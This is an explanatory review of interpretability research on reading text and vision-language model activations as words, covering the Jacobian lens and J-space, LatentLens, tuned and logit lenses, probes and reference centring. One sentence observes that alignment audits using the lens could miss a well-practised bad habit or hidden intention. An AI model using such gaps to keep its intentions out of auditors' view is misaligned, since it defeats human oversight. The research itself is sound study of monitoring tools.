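To test which part of the concept vectors affects what the model says, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using either the pure lens vectors or one part of the concept vectors, all scaled to the same size. A second experiment used 90 two-step questions and swapped the unspoken intermediate answer, for example China for France. In that experiment, the J-space component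 held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item: target in top five | Two-step question: target answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The results in the first column are not very surprising, because the method picks lens vectors for their effect on output words, so swapping them should change the words. The results on two-step questions are harder to explain this way, because the swapped concept is an intermediate step and not the answer. Swaps of the intermediate concept also took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, which suggests that they don't work merely because the vector for "France" contains a little of "Paris".

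The remainder also does better on the two-step questions, at 28%, but most of that effect disappears when the researchers stop the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. The remainder therefore seems to influence the answer mainly by causing those layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

### Wrapping a line without the count

All these tasks require the model to state or reason about something. Much of what a language model does is more routine, and Gurnee and colleagues tested whether routine work also uses the J-space.

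Researchers gave the model eleven passages broken into fixed-width lines. To continue them correctly, the model has to track roughly how many characters each line holds. It did this correctly on nearly every trial, yet essentially no numbers appeared in the J-lens. In one passage, the researchers swapped the lens vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties at every position, and the line still broke in the same place.

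They then asked the model directly about the same text. When they asked how long the line was, the model answered "46", numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions, and the swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the model answered "F", for "forty", and the swap changed this to "S". Numbers appeared at even more positions than before, although the model never output a number.

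The information must have been in the activations all along, since the line breaks depended on it, but it took a verbal form only when the task called for one. The correct line breaks with no count in the readout are stronger evidence of this than the swap's lack of effect during line wrapping, because without counts in the readout there was little to exchange.

A companion experiment used eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. In one, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language. Its example of a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But when prompted to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish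 text. The pattern held across the passages, and the answers to direct questions changed on essentially every trial.

Unlike the character count, the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, including those where changing it made no difference. So a word can appear in the readout even when the model isn't using it for the task. However, the researchers edited only the positions of the question, so when the model continued the passage it could still have drawn on the unedited Spanish text, including whatever the J-space held there.

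The study calls the two kinds of processing flexible and automatic. In flexible processing, the model has to report a piece of information or pass it to whatever operation the prompt asks for. Automatic processing is well-practised and doesn't depend on the J-space.

To test the division more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage barely dropped. Scores on two-step reasoning fell to near zero under the heaviest version of the removal, and translation and summarising fell below the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps.

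The categories are partly circular, since the study suggests that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which category a new task will fall into. Alignment audits use the lens to look for hidden intentions, but a well-practised bad habit might never show up in it.

### Is ninety per cent of the content unsayable?

The J-space holds less than a tenth of the variance, but this doesn't show that more than nine-tenths of what the model represents can't be put into words.

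A component's share of the variance doesn't measure how much information it carries. Suppose an activation contains one number that is always +10 or −10 and ten numbers that are each +1 or −1, all independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The first number accounts for about 91% of the variance but carries only one of the eleven bits of information. For the J-lens, Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the averaging selects may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. Real models also have large components that carry little information, such as the outlier dimensions in Pythia and the huge vector that Cancedda found at the first position in LLaMa2.

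A model may still be able to state content that is outside the J-space. The character count was outside it while the model wrapped lines, but the model stated the count as soon as someone asked. The same content can also be inside and outside the J-space at once, in different forms, so the part of a concept vector outside the J-space may partly duplicate the part inside it.

Gurnee and colleagues examined the rest with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. They counted a dictionary entry as part of the J-space if it lined up with a small number of lens vectors. After they excluded entries that simply trigger the next word, the J-space share peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. The entries furthest from the J-space were mostly syntax and bookkeeping. One responds to the loop variable in code that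 counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third to section headings in papers. All three are easy to describe in English, but none has a single token, and there is little reason for the model's output to mention them.

This inventory relies on a dictionary that divides up activations imperfectly, as the researchers acknowledge, and on a selection of examples. The J-lens is also likely to miss syntax, whether or not a model could talk about it, because grammatical features change from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues show that averaging over later positions suppresses whatever changes quickly. They propose a family of lenses that can be set to pick up fast-changing features, but so far they have tried them only on small models.

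Some properties, like "adjective" in the earlier test, don't show up prominently in the lens even though they have everyday names. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for four properties of a text, including verb tense, and removed the J-space part from each probe. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, the name of the imagined property typically rose in the lens and the probe hardly moved. Someone reading only the lens's top words could have got the tense wrong in both cases.

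## How much of an image representation reads as words

Researchers developed the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens on text, where a model predicts a word at every position. A model's output at an image patch isn't used, so researchers check a readout there against the picture instead of the next word. Their estimates of the share of visual tokens whose readouts are words that fit the picture range from 6.5% to 86%, depending on the model, the lens and what counts as a fit.

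### Counting exact object names

The lowest of these figures comes from Neo and colleagues, whose 2024 study found LLaVA's visual tokens gradually becoming more like words that describe the picture. They took 170 photographs from COCO, a standard collection with labelled objects. Each showed an object about half as wide and a third as high as the picture. At every patch on the object, they checked whether the logit lens's top token was the name of the object's class. In the best layer for each image, 23.7% of the patches matched in LLaVA. The same test on Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model, gave 6.5% over 253 photographs. The best layer was late in both models, averaging about layer 26 of 33 in LLaVA and 25 of 29 in Qwen2-VL.

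The test picked the best layer separately for each image, which raises the score and can't be done without already knowing the answer. But it counted only the class name, so it gave no credit for other words that may describe the image. At patches on a patterned sweater, for example, the logit lens gave "swe", "diam" and "cross", apparently for the sweater and the diamonds on it. In a photograph of a child in a go-kart, it gave "look" and "gaz" where one might expect "face".

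Patches with a low score can still contain information about the object. In another experiment, on 4,318 images with smaller objects, Neo and colleagues replaced some visual tokens with an average token before they entered the language model. When they replaced the tokens on the object and a one-patch border around it, about 33 in all, LLaVA left the object out of 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it, compared with only 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens. Visual tokens don't decode into meaningful words at that stage, so the logit lens could not have shown this information.

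### Comparing patches with words in sentences

The logit lens compares an activation with one fixed vector per token from the model's last step, and EmbeddingLens does the same with vectors from the first step. Krojer and colleagues argue that an activation from the middle of a model is more like other activations from the middle than like either kind of vector. Their method, LatentLens, runs about 3 million short descriptions of pictures through the language model, without images, and stores the words' activations at eight layers, keeping up to 20 occurrences of each token. To read a visual token, it computes the token's cosine similarity with every stored activation, from any layer, and returns the closest five with the sentences they came from.

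For a patch showing a clock tower, for example, one of the closest matches is the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The language model's activation at "clocks" also carries some information about the tower and the gold from earlier in the phrase, which the word's entry in the embedding matrix can't include. The sentences also solve the problem of split words, because a match such as "elf" can be traced in the library to the middle of "belfry".

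Krojer and colleagues tried the three methods on 15 vision-language models. They built nine by pairing three language models with three image encoders and training only the connector, on detailed captions. The other six already existed. Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens.

LatentLens was also far ahead in the four pairings where they trained a tuned lens:

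| Image encoder and language model | LatentLens | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with OLMo-7B | 72.3% | 25.2% | 34.3% |
| SigLIP with Qwen2-7B | 74.3% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| DINOv2 with LLaMA3-8B | 77.4% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| SigLIP with LLaMA3-8B | 62.3% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

The tuned lens probably scores low because it learns to match the model's final prediction, and nothing in caption training makes that prediction meaningful at an image patch. In the OLMo pairing, the tuned lens raised the score in early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 percentage points in the last layers.

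In pictures of printed text, the logit lens tends to return a continuation of the word shown instead of the word itself. At a patch containing the word "couch", LatentLens gave "couch" and the logit lens gave "potato", which follows "couch" as "Obama" follows "Barack".

Even before the language model's first layer, a visual token's closest matches in the library were usually text representations from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than words as they enter the model. In one pairing, the closest matches came from layer 16 regardless of which layer the visual token came from.

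Krojer and colleagues' explanation is that the image encoder has already mixed information from across the picture into each visual token, while a word's input vector is the same in every sentence and the model needs several layers to fit it to its context. In the nine models they built, visual tokens changed little, often keeping a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their own input vectors up to the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Visual tokens therefore share coordinates with text from a different depth, which would explain why comparing them with words' input embeddings works unevenly.

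The same match with later text layers appeared in all six existing models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers had also trained the language model on images, visual tokens at the input matched text representations from layer 4 and changed much more as they passed through the model.

### What counts as interpretable

The figure of 68% depends on GPT-5's judgement. Krojer and colleagues gave it the picture, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words closest to the visual token. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of those words named something visible in the box, described something related to it, such as a mood or an activity, or named something elsewhere in the picture.

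About 65 to 75% of the fitting words named something visible in the box. If visual tokens divide in the same proportions, only about half of them have such a word.

The researchers checked GPT-5's judgements by labelling 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict in 84.4% of cases, and Cohen's kappa was 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That is good enough for comparing methods whose scores differ by 36 points or more, although the researchers who labelled the cases had also designed LatentLens.

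LatentLens has an advantage because its library contains only words that people use to describe pictures, while the other two methods draw on the whole vocabulary, including fragments of computer code. The most frequent fitting matches included words such as "white", "black" and "background", which suit many patches. With a connector trained for only 100 steps, the judge still passed about 12% of visual tokens, a rate the researchers describe as near-random. Luck therefore can't explain a score of 68%, but it could account for a fair part of a score of 24%.

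A patch passes if at least one of its five words fits, so passing doesn't mean that the words describe the patch. A patch on a striped cotton sleeve passes if one of its words is "white", even if the other four are wrong and none mentions stripes, cotton or a sleeve. The score counts passing patches, so it would be the same whether the words captured one per cent of the activation's content or nearly all of it.

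When Krojer and colleagues retrained the same connector from a different random start, the score changed by only 0.4 points, but on average only about half of each patch's five closest tokens stayed the same. The new words were still highly similar in meaning, so the general idea seems stable and the choice of word partly arbitrary.

The score also doesn't include any benefit from LatentLens's sentences. The researchers showed the judge only single words, because full sentences led it to find connections that weren't there. They also compared words and sentences by hand in 50 cases that the judge had already passed. The words before the match improved the description in 64% of these cases, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%.

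### Differences between models

Among the six existing models, the scores for LatentLens varied widely:

| Model | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% |

The two lowest scores belong to models with more than 30 billion parameters, but Molmo-72B is larger than either and scored 78%, so size alone doesn't explain the low scores. The training recipe may matter more. Krojer and colleagues followed Molmo's recipe for their nine models, most of which also scored between 60 and 85% at every layer. They leave it to future work to explain why the larger models behave less consistently, so for now one model's score is a poor guide to another's.

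An image encoder did not have to be trained on text for its visual tokens to be interpretable. With LLaMA3, 77% of the visual tokens from DINOv2, which learned from images alone, were interpretable, compared with 62% of those from SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text.

Caption scores showed the opposite pattern, averaging 4.4 out of 10 for models with DINOv2 and 6.8 for models with CLIP or SigLIP. A model can evidently describe a picture badly even when many of its visual tokens have a fitting word. A loosely fitting word such as "animal" or "brown" is enough to pass the judge, but a good caption has to name the species.

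The connector learned from captions in all nine models, which introduced language even when the encoder had been trained without it. So the result doesn't show that images alone lead to word-like vectors either.

### Following a word back into the image encoder

None of these methods can directly read activations inside the image encoder, which has its own width and its own coordinates. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, get around this with a version of the Jacobian lens. A derivative needs no shared coordinates: one can always ask how a small change at a patch in the encoder would move the language model's final activations. Their method, MC-Lens, computes this through the rest of the encoder, the connector and the whole language model, and averages it:

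J_ℓ = average over examples and patches p of [sum over text positions q of ∂h_final(q)/∂h_encoder,ℓ(p)]

Multiplying an encoder activation by this matrix gives a vector of the language model's width, which the unembedding matrix can then score as usual. A second set of matrices covers the layers of the language model. For these, Huang and Wang changed the method of Gurnee and colleagues. They count effects only on text positions, because the model outputs nothing at image positions. They also average over image, text and formatting positions separately before combining the three, so that the many image positions don't dominate.

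They tested the method on Qwen3-VL-8B by giving it 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object, without a question. For each photograph, they averaged the activations over all patches, subtracted the average activation for other photographs, and looked for the object's name among the top ten tokens. At layer 32, late in the language model, the name or another one-word form of it appeared for 69.5% of the photographs. Without the subtraction, the names almost never appeared.

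The name became easier to read toward the end of the encoder and stayed about as readable through the connector. It became harder to read at the start of the language model, then became easier to read than it had been in the encoder. So words were readable before the picture reached the language model, at least in the sense that the encoder's activations would push the model toward saying them. Most of the nine models tested, which came from three families, also showed this rise within the language model. In DeepSeek-VL2 Small the names stayed hard to read throughout, and in the full-size DeepSeek-VL2 they became hard to read again in the last few layers.

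The 69.5% and the 68% from LatentLens measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. Huang and Wang looked for the name of the main object, once per photograph. In LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues looked for a word at each patch and accepted any that fit.

What is readable also depends on the position and the question, so any estimate of how much of a picture reads as words has to specify both. For a picture of a blue cup and a yellow book, Huang and Wang read the activation just before the model's answer. "Cup" ranked above "book" when they asked about the object on the left, and below it when they asked about the object on the right. In many of the same layers, "blue" was more readable with the question about the cup and "yellow" with the question about the book, although neither question mentioned colour.

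### More words than the name

A picture of a bicycle doesn't give the model the token "bicycle", as a text that mentions one does, so Huang and Wang expected the concept to be spread over more words. They tried describing concepts with two kinds of token sets. One collected different forms of the name, such as "bike", "bicycles" and translations. The other came from the kind of sparse sum that defines the J-space. They searched the whole vocabulary and added, one at a time, the lens vectors that best rebuilt what was distinctive about an activation. For a bicycle, the first 15 tokens included "bicycle", "bike" and "road", and further steps added "riders", "handle", "gravel" and "fork".

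They applied this to the activation just before the model's answer when it had to name the country of the Canadian flag. The five tokens with the largest weights were:

| Token | Weight in the sum | Rank in the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 42.1 | 1 |
| Canadian | 40.7 | 7 |
| maple | 22.6 | 116 |
| .c | 13.4 | 865 |
| bc | 10.1 | 7,376 |

Anyone looking only at the top ten would see that the model had recognised Canada but would miss the maple. The last two tokens are harder to interpret. "bc" could stand for British Columbia, or its vector may just have happened to fit what was left over.

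Across 46 flags and 100 photographs, the token sets found by the search reconstructed the activations substantially better than the forms of the name did. But they contained fewer of the ten highest-ranked tokens than the largest set of name forms did. So the highest-ranked words are partly different from the words that best account for the activation. Huang and Wang showed this at a text position, after the model had processed the question. They expect the spread to be especially pronounced in vision-language models, but they didn't run the same search on individual image patches.

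### How similar the two spaces are

These methods work only if pictures and words correspond in some way inside the model. Jeong and Song found in *Understanding the Visual Projection Space of Multimodal LLMs* that the connector's output vectors in LLaVA, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-2 lie in narrow, low-dimensional cones. Because these vectors all point in roughly the same direction, cosine similarity is less informative about what any one of them encodes.

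Earlier work of this kind had led Krojer and colleagues to assume that images and text occupied separate cones, so at first they didn't look for the nearest words. When they did look, many of the words made sense. They now consider the idea of separate cones too simple.

Huang and Wang tracked how this correspondence developed as they trained a connector between CLIP and a Gemma language model. They compared the average activation for a photograph with the average activation for a text naming an object. A good measure should rate kayak photographs as more similar to the text "kayak" than other photographs are. Cosine similarity between the full activations stayed close to chance throughout training. When they compared the activations only along the lens vectors for the concept, the scores separated the photographs increasingly well. Pictures and words thus came to agree along a few directions,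 but the rest of the activation hid this agreement in the full comparison. Averaging over the whole picture may have hidden it further, because it mixes the kayak with the water.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow asked whether different models arrange words in the same relative positions. If they do, a single rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, should map one model's lens vectors onto another's. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, to the image patches of Qwen3-VL-2B. They then tested it on "elephant" and "dog", which were not among those words. They subtracted Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the result and added it to the patches of a dog photograph, after which Qwen identified the dog as an elephant.

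The effect was local. Murphy and Brostow placed two dog photographs side by side and added rotated vectors to only one half, using 24 pairs of objects and four language models. Qwen named the new object in that half in 92% of tests. It did so in 100% of tests with its own vectors and in none with a rotation fitted to shuffled words.

Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, which might explain the match. So Murphy and Brostow also tried 19 image classifiers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. A rotated word vector raised the odds of the right class about twentyfold. But measured in log odds, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and in the other direction, from classifier to language model, the figure was 20%. Two-thirds of the effect also went to closely related classes. When an image model is trained without text, its representations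 seem to match a language model's on broad kinds of thing much more than on exact ones.

DINOv2 behaved differently here than in the work of Krojer and colleagues. Its activations resembled those of language models, but its lens vectors didn't, and they scored worse than a baseline with randomised layers. The two results are compatible because LatentLens compares activations after a connector has learned from captions, whereas DINOv2 alone never learned to output anything like a word. Its activations may therefore be organised like those of a language model without pushing toward any word.

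These experiments show that the directions for words correspond across models. They give little evidence of how much of an image's representation lies along those directions, because Murphy and Brostow fitted and tested the rotation only on things that have names.

### Words against probes

Training a probe on the same visual tokens can show what the words leave out. Krojer and colleagues point out that the logit lens is itself a kind of linear probe, but its weights come from the vocabulary instead of labelled examples. Suppose a model stores a surface's brightness in the first of two numbers and its roughness in the second, and the word "rough" has the vector (1, 0.5). A smooth, bright plate at (1, 0) scores 1 for "rough", while a rough, dark stone at (0, 1) scores only 0.5. A probe trained on labelled surfaces would learn to use only the second number and would classify both correctly.

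A fair comparison would therefore test how well the best words and a trained probe each identify one property from the same visual tokens, using new pictures. Several studies have done part of this.

According to Huang and Wang's summary, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models' answers with direct readouts of the image encoder's features on the same visual tasks. The direct readouts did better, and the relevant information was still accessible in the connector and the language model. So a model's answers can omit visual information that its activations contain. But the comparison used finished answers, which can be wrong even when the right word ranks high at an image patch.

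*Encoded but Unused* (2026) trains probes for objects and their attributes, and illustrates both with the logit lens. At the patches showing a plate, the lens gave nothing useful in early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. For two other objects, "hat" and "bowl" ranked at the top from the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" followed later. So a visual token can read as a colour, a material or a simple shape. Three examples don't show how often this happens, or how often a probe would detect a property that the lens misses.

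*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) studies a model that estimates the depth of water on flooded streets from photographs. Linear probes detected the depth mainly in the last of the layers that bring in the image. The logit lens gave incoherent fragments in layers 3 to 23 and meaningful words only in layers 28 to 38. The two methods agree about where the information becomes accessible, which is a weaker result than agreeing about the depth in each photograph. Number words in late layers are also less surprising because the model's task was to output a number.

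Other probing work looks at properties that are already easy to describe in words. *Line of Sight* (2025), for example, trains linear probes on averaged visual tokens in LLaVA-NeXT to predict the image's class.

In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, nouns made up 45 to 50% of the closest matches and adjectives about 5%. Colour words made up 5 to 6% in early layers and about 3% in late ones, while words for shape and texture made up less than 1%. The researchers warn that descriptions of pictures mostly name objects, so the library favours nouns. The low figure for texture may reflect what people write about photographs more than what the visual tokens encode.

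Colour isn't always readable either. Before developing LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues trained models to list, in order, the colours in images made up of coloured squares. Surprisingly few visual tokens had colour words as their nearest input embeddings, and the nearest words made sense less often than for natural photographs.

Huang and Wang got clearer results by supplying the words. They gave MC-Lens a short list of colours or materials and labelled each patch in the encoder with the highest-scoring word. In a kitchen scene, the labels were "yellow" on a banana, "red" on an apple and "blue" on a bowl. In a desk scene, they were "glass" on a bottle and "ceramic" on a cup, but the material labels were more scattered and some extended past the edges of the objects. A word could be used as a label if it ranked anywhere in the top 10,000 tokens, so many of these words might never appear in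 a list of the top five. The two scenes show that the method can work, but they don't give a success rate.

Position is a special case because a patch's place in the sequence already gives its place in the picture. Krojer and colleagues trained a connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, instead of writing captions. The share of interpretable visual tokens fell by 34 points, and none of the closest words matched those from the caption model. The few words that still fitted were generic, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Visual tokens seem to read as words largely because the connector is trained on captions, so a property that captions rarely mention is less likely to become readable.

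Counts sometimes appear as words, but not necessarily at the objects being counted. Neo and colleagues found number words at background patches in a picture of several apples. When they replaced the visual tokens there, the numbers still appeared and the model's description didn't change, so the language model may have produced the number words without getting a count from those patches.

Word readouts clearly recover many object names and often colours, and sometimes a material or a simple shape. These studies don't test words and probes in the same way on the same visual tokens for position, depth, count, texture or finer differences of shape. So if "rough" is missing from a readout, the activation may or may not encode roughness. Huang and Wang suggest using images, video or sound as readouts for content that is hard to put into words.

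## Misleading and unused words in image readouts

A word that appears in a readout can also mislead. It may not describe the patch, as when a readout gives "potato" for a picture of the word "couch". Comparing the readout with the picture can expose this kind of error. A word may also describe the patch correctly even though the model doesn't use it when answering. The readout is then right about the activation but doesn't show what the model does with it. Testing whether the model uses a word requires an experiment that changes the activation.

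### Reading ahead

When a patch shows a printed word, its visual token can resemble the model's activation just after reading that word. The logit lens then returns the word that usually follows, which is how Krojer and colleagues got "potato". At some other patches, it returned the word that came next in the printed text. That error is easy to miss because the returned word does appear in the image, just after the one in the patch.

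LatentLens returned the printed words themselves, because it doesn't predict what comes next. The examples come from one pairing, OLMo with CLIP, and Krojer and colleagues don't report how often such cases occur. With DINOv2, which never learned from text, patches of printed text gave generic words such as "screenshot", so predicting what comes next probably requires an encoder that can distinguish printed words.

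### Words that fit every picture

*When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to 11 patches from four pictures, in layers 26 to 28. The top tokens were mostly punctuation and small words such as "a", "in" and "by".

The researchers attribute the misleading words to the way training makes visual tokens compatible with text. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the embeddings of training captions. The leading directions were nearly the same for several collections of text, so they seem to reflect language in general more than any particular topic. Visual tokens overlapped heavily with these directions. When the researchers removed the overlap, the same patches gave words such as "bench", "doorway", "deck" and "refrigerator", although one gave a stray character.

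Removing these directions changed the models' descriptions as well as the readout. The share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's descriptions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were in the image.

Huang and Wang propose a simpler cause, a large component that nearly all images share. In their readouts, tokens such as "photo" and "image" came near the top for almost every photograph. Their correction, reference centring, subtracts the average activation μ over a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens:

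centred readout(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ (h − μ)))

The three-word vocabulary from earlier shows how this works. Suppose that a patch on a cat has the activation (3, 2) and that the average over photographs is (1, 3):

| Activation | "cat" | "dog" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the cat, (3, 2) | 3 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Average photograph, (1, 3) | 1 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Difference, (2, −1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

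Centring moves "cat" from last place to first. Subtracting each word's average score from its score, without changing the activation, also gives the last row. This is per-word calibration, and apart from normalisation it is the same correction as centring. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, needed per-word calibration to read words from inside a CLIP encoder. Even with it, the method was only picking the right word from 45 candidates, which is much easier than finding it among 32,000 tokens.

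After centring, the words describe how an activation differs from the average photograph, which is not always what it contains. In the toy case, centring moves an empty patch from (0, 0) to (−1, −3). Its scores are then −1 for "cat", −2.6 for "dog" and −4 for "the", so the top word is "cat" even though the original activation had no component in the "cat" direction. Similarly, if the reference set were full of people, "person" would rank lower for a picture of a person.

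The benefit of centring also depends on how one reads the image. When Huang and Wang averaged over all patches, centring raised the success rate for object names from 0.8% to 69.5%. But it lowered the rate from 6.3% to 1.6% when they read each patch separately and kept each word's best score, possibly because taking the best of hundreds of scores favours chance extremes, which matter more once the shared component is gone.

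We can't tell from the 11 patches which explanation is right. Saini and colleagues replace a visual token's coordinates along the caption directions with the average for text. This also removes anything that all images share along those directions, so both explanations predict the same improvement.

### Words in the wrong place

The word read from an image patch may describe something elsewhere in the picture, because information about an object can spread to nearby patches. Some of this spreading happens before the language model starts. Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA dropped an object from 33% of its descriptions when they replaced only the visual tokens on the object, about 13 on average, and from 72% when they also replaced those on its border. The border patches must therefore have carried a good deal of information about the object. The word "dog" on a patch of grass beside a dog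 may be a correct reading of the activation, but it is wrong about where the dog is.

Some image encoders store facts about the whole picture in background patches with unusually large activations. LLaVA had about three of these patches per picture, but replacing them removed the object from only 5% of descriptions, so information about the object did not seem to collect in a few patches far from it.

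Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, argue that more is lost inside the language model. They mapped the probability that the logit lens gives a chosen word, such as "cat", at each patch. In Qwen2.5-VL, the maps were often sparse and only partly on the object. They attribute this to attention mixing visual tokens with text tokens, which lets information about the image drift away from its patch.

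That explanation is incomplete. Attention copies information, so a visual token doesn't change when a text position attends to it. In these models the image comes before the question, so visual tokens can't take in information from the question either. The drift would have to come from visual tokens mixing with one another or from later layers overwriting their earlier content.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's own mathematics suggests another cause. Ordinary training counts only errors in the text, and no text position reads a visual token after the last layer, so the gradient there is exactly zero:

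∂(text loss) / ∂h_final(visual token) = 0

A poor map at that layer therefore doesn't show that the model has lost track of the cat.

### Training a model to satisfy the lens

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tried to fix the maps by rewarding the model when patches on a cat read as "cat". Given a box around the cat, they fine-tuned the model to lower the following quantity along with its usual text loss:

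lens loss = average inside the box of −log p(cat) + average outside the box of −log(1 − p(cat))

Here p(cat) is the probability the logit lens assigns to "cat" at a patch in the last layer. The table compares the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with versions fine-tuned with and without this loss.

| Test | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With lens loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the map with the object | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
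| "Is there a …?" questions, trained on such questions | 86.8% | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| The same questions, trained only on locating objects | 86.8% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Pointing at an object, median error in pixels | 7.07 | 6.95 | 6.30 |
| General questions about images (VQAv2) | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |

The loss directly trains for the improvement in the first row, so that improvement alone is little reason to think the map is better evidence. The other rows measure the model's text output, and their gains show that the training changed more than the map. But the lens loss also gives the model extra information about where objects are, through the boxes. In the second row, ordinary fine-tuning used only questions with "yes" or "no" answers, so part of the gain may come from the boxes.

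None of this shows that the model uses the words in the map to answer. The loss acts on the last layer, which no other position reads from, so the model could lower the loss by writing "cat" there without affecting any answer. Applying the loss to layers 13 to 16, where later layers could still use the words, gave 91.4% on the second test, compared with 93.9% for the last layer. If the benefit came from making the words available to the answer, one would expect the earlier layers to do at least as well.

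Readouts are also most useful when a model is wrong. A lens trained to agree with human labels might keep showing the right label while the model answers something else. A good test would be to use pictures that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, check whether the map matches the picture or the answer, and then edit the word to see whether the answer changes. So far, the lens loss has produced clearer maps and a somewhat better model, but these results don't show that one explains the other, or how the original model worked.

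### Words that come from the question

If the question comes before the image, visual tokens can take in words from it through attention. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* measured the effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 39 photographs and 13 kinds of object. It compared how high a word ranked at the image positions, out of 32,000 tokens, depending on whether the object was in the picture and whether the question named it. These are the median ranks:

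| Word | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the picture | 16 | about 11 |
| Absent object named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent object not named | 430 | 3,142 |

Naming a lamp in the question made "lamp" more readable in pictures with no lamp. A rank of 111 is in the top 0.4% of the vocabulary, so that number alone might lead someone to conclude that the model had seen a lamp. But the signal is weak compared with that for objects that are present, and comparing it with the signal for absent objects that weren't named shows how much of it came from the question.

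Putting the image before the question keeps the visual tokens from picking up words from the question, because each position in these models can attend only to earlier ones. If the question has to come first, the fair baseline for a word is its rank when the same question is paired with pictures that lack the object it names.

### The lamp that wasn't there

The same post gives an example of readable evidence that doesn't affect the answer. When asked "Is there a lamp in this image?", LLaVA answered yes for all 39 pictures without a lamp and in all 39 tests with one. Its leaning toward "yes" began to rise around layer 13 and followed almost the same curve in both cases, even though the words at the image positions clearly differed.

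The next test in the post used the same pictures but had the model choose between two objects, such as "a lamp or a dog", with each pair given in both orders. The model named the right object in 77 of 78 trials, counting two answers of "Dalmatian" as "dog". Its only real error was calling a phone a car. So the model could use what it had encoded about the picture, but the yes-or-no question didn't make it do so.

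However, the forced choice is an easier task. The model can choose correctly between a lamp and a dog by finding more evidence for the dog than for the lamp, whereas answering "no" to the lamp requires it to classify the evidence for a lamp as too weak. The high score therefore shows that the model had encoded the dog, but not that it had encoded the absence of a lamp.

LLaVA-1.5 does not always say yes. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report that it reached 86.2% accuracy on POPE, a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, where always answering "yes" would score 50%. The bias in the post may have been much worse than usual because of how the question was worded, which objects were chosen, or because the question came before the image.

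### Errors with the right word inside

*Encoded but Unused*, from October 2026, tries to measure how often a model that answers wrongly has still encoded the right evidence. If a model says a red traffic light is green, it either never encoded the red, which the paper calls a representation failure, or encoded the red but failed to use it, which the paper calls a utilisation failure. The paper estimates the share of each for questions about the colour, material and shape of objects, using 6,074 photographs and two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The image always precedes the question, so words read from the image can't be repeated from the question.

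The study's probe, VELens, starts from the logit lens. For a yellow car, it takes each visual token inside the car's box and finds the highest-ranked form of "yellow". The token's score is the share of competing colour words that rank below that form. VELens combines these scores into one number per layer, and a small classifier trained on labelled objects uses the numbers from all layers to predict whether the model has encoded "yellow". A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself.

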